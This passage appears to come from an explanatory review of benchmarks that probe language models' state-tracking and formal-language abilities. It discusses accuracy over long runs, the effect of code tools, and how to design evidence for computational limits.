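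Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct from step 60 onwards. The paper describes this as predicting a correct step only about 25% of the time, which greatly understates the model's accuracy. If every step were equally likely to fail, 60 correct steps in a quarter of runs would mean about 98% accuracy per step. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 steps.

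Newer models had no clear advantage. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, nine months after the tested version of Gemini, but did worse. The comparison used each model's default settings, and GPT-5.4 averaged about 6,000 tokens per run, compared with 37,000 for Gemini. Part of this gap is because Gemini's runs lasted longer, but Gemini may also have reasoned more at each step.

In theory, a model needs only the current tape to carry out the next step, but the models did better when they could also see the earlier steps. Lima and colleagues suggest that the previous explanations help the model get the next step right. Because each run ended at the first mistake, these explanations had always led to correct tapes, so the models had no errors of their own to repeat.

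Regular languages alone provide the clearest evidence that grammar class is the wrong way to rank difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) divides tasks for finite automata by their algebraic structure. The easier categories exclude counting in cycles. A harder category, called soluble, includes parity and tracking four items through swaps, and the most general category includes tracking five.

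Frontier models did well on the easier groups but fell to chance on the harder ones when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. All these tasks are regular, and those based on solvable groups are also in TC0. A model can therefore fail on a long regular task even if it can check short strings from a context-sensitive language.

*PermuFormer* (2026) compared general models with a transformer trained specifically on permutations. In a test of 150 problems with 5, 8 or 11 items, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were only moderately accurate without tools. The specialised model solved all the sampled problems with mid-sized permutations. It had been trained on the notation, which the general models had to learn from the prompt.

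### What code tools change

Ordinary programs can solve every task in ChomskyBench in less than a millisecond. A model with a code tool would only have to understand the task, write a correct program and run it. No one seems to have published results for ChomskyBench or *RELIC* with code tools, so it is unknown how much higher the scores would be.

Results in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (July 2026) suggest a large gain on a different kind of task, computing exact totals and similar results from long lists of records. A Qwen model and a Gemma model both solved all 1,200 tasks with code. With a method that kept a compact summary inside the model, Qwen solved 91.1% and Gemma solved 99.3%.

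Tools don't remove every source of error. Sato notes that a model with a calculator might have no upper limit on multiplication, but could still fail to use it or misread the result. A model given the *RELIC* prompt could make a similar error by copying one of the several hundred rules incorrectly into its program. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues for handing long calculations to tools, and its tests on permutation puzzles include a condition in which models can use a search program.

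A perfect score with code would be weak evidence about the transformer's computational class because, as Cui and colleagues point out, a system that can run Python is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. This hardly matters to users, who need the right answer and can let the program supply the memory. But a researcher who wants to know what the transformer computes has to test it without the tool, or at least report results with and without the tool separately.

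### What would count as evidence

A finite automaton can recognise any finite set of strings, so a model in the lowest class of the hierarchy could score perfectly on strings of up to 50 symbols. A low score doesn't place a model in a class either, because the model may have learned a general method but apply it with occasional errors.

Testing several sizes of the same model at many input lengths would be more informative. Suppose a small model is reliable up to 20 symbols, a medium one up to 40 and a large one up to 80. The larger models handle longer inputs, but all three may be using methods that fail at some length. If the large model instead stayed accurate at every length until it filled its context window, it would more likely have learned a general method. Its chain of thought would also have to grow as that method requires, which the chains of thought in *RELIC* did not do.

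The languages also need careful matching. A good pair would be the language of binary strings followed by their reverse and the language of binary strings followed by a copy. The first is context-free and the second is not, but both have the same alphabet and lengths, and both require the model to compare every letter with a partner. The incorrect strings should differ from correct ones by a single letter. If a model handled the reversed strings at every length but began to fail on the copies at a length that barely changed with model size, this would be much better evidence of a boundary than the drop in ChomskyBench.

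Success on the copies would not be evidence that a model can handle the hardest context-sensitive languages, or even the hardest indexed ones. A test of the indexed class should include the tables of satisfiable formulas, with enough variables that a model can't check every assignment. None of these benchmarks does this. Sinha and colleagues varied size and length together, but only for addition.

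Researchers can avoid the problem of finite test lengths by showing the model only a bounded amount of text at a time. Schuurmans and colleagues checked Gemini 1.5 Pro rule by rule in this way, so their result covers runs of any length, provided that the model's outputs never vary. The result applies to the model together with the outside program that holds the tape.
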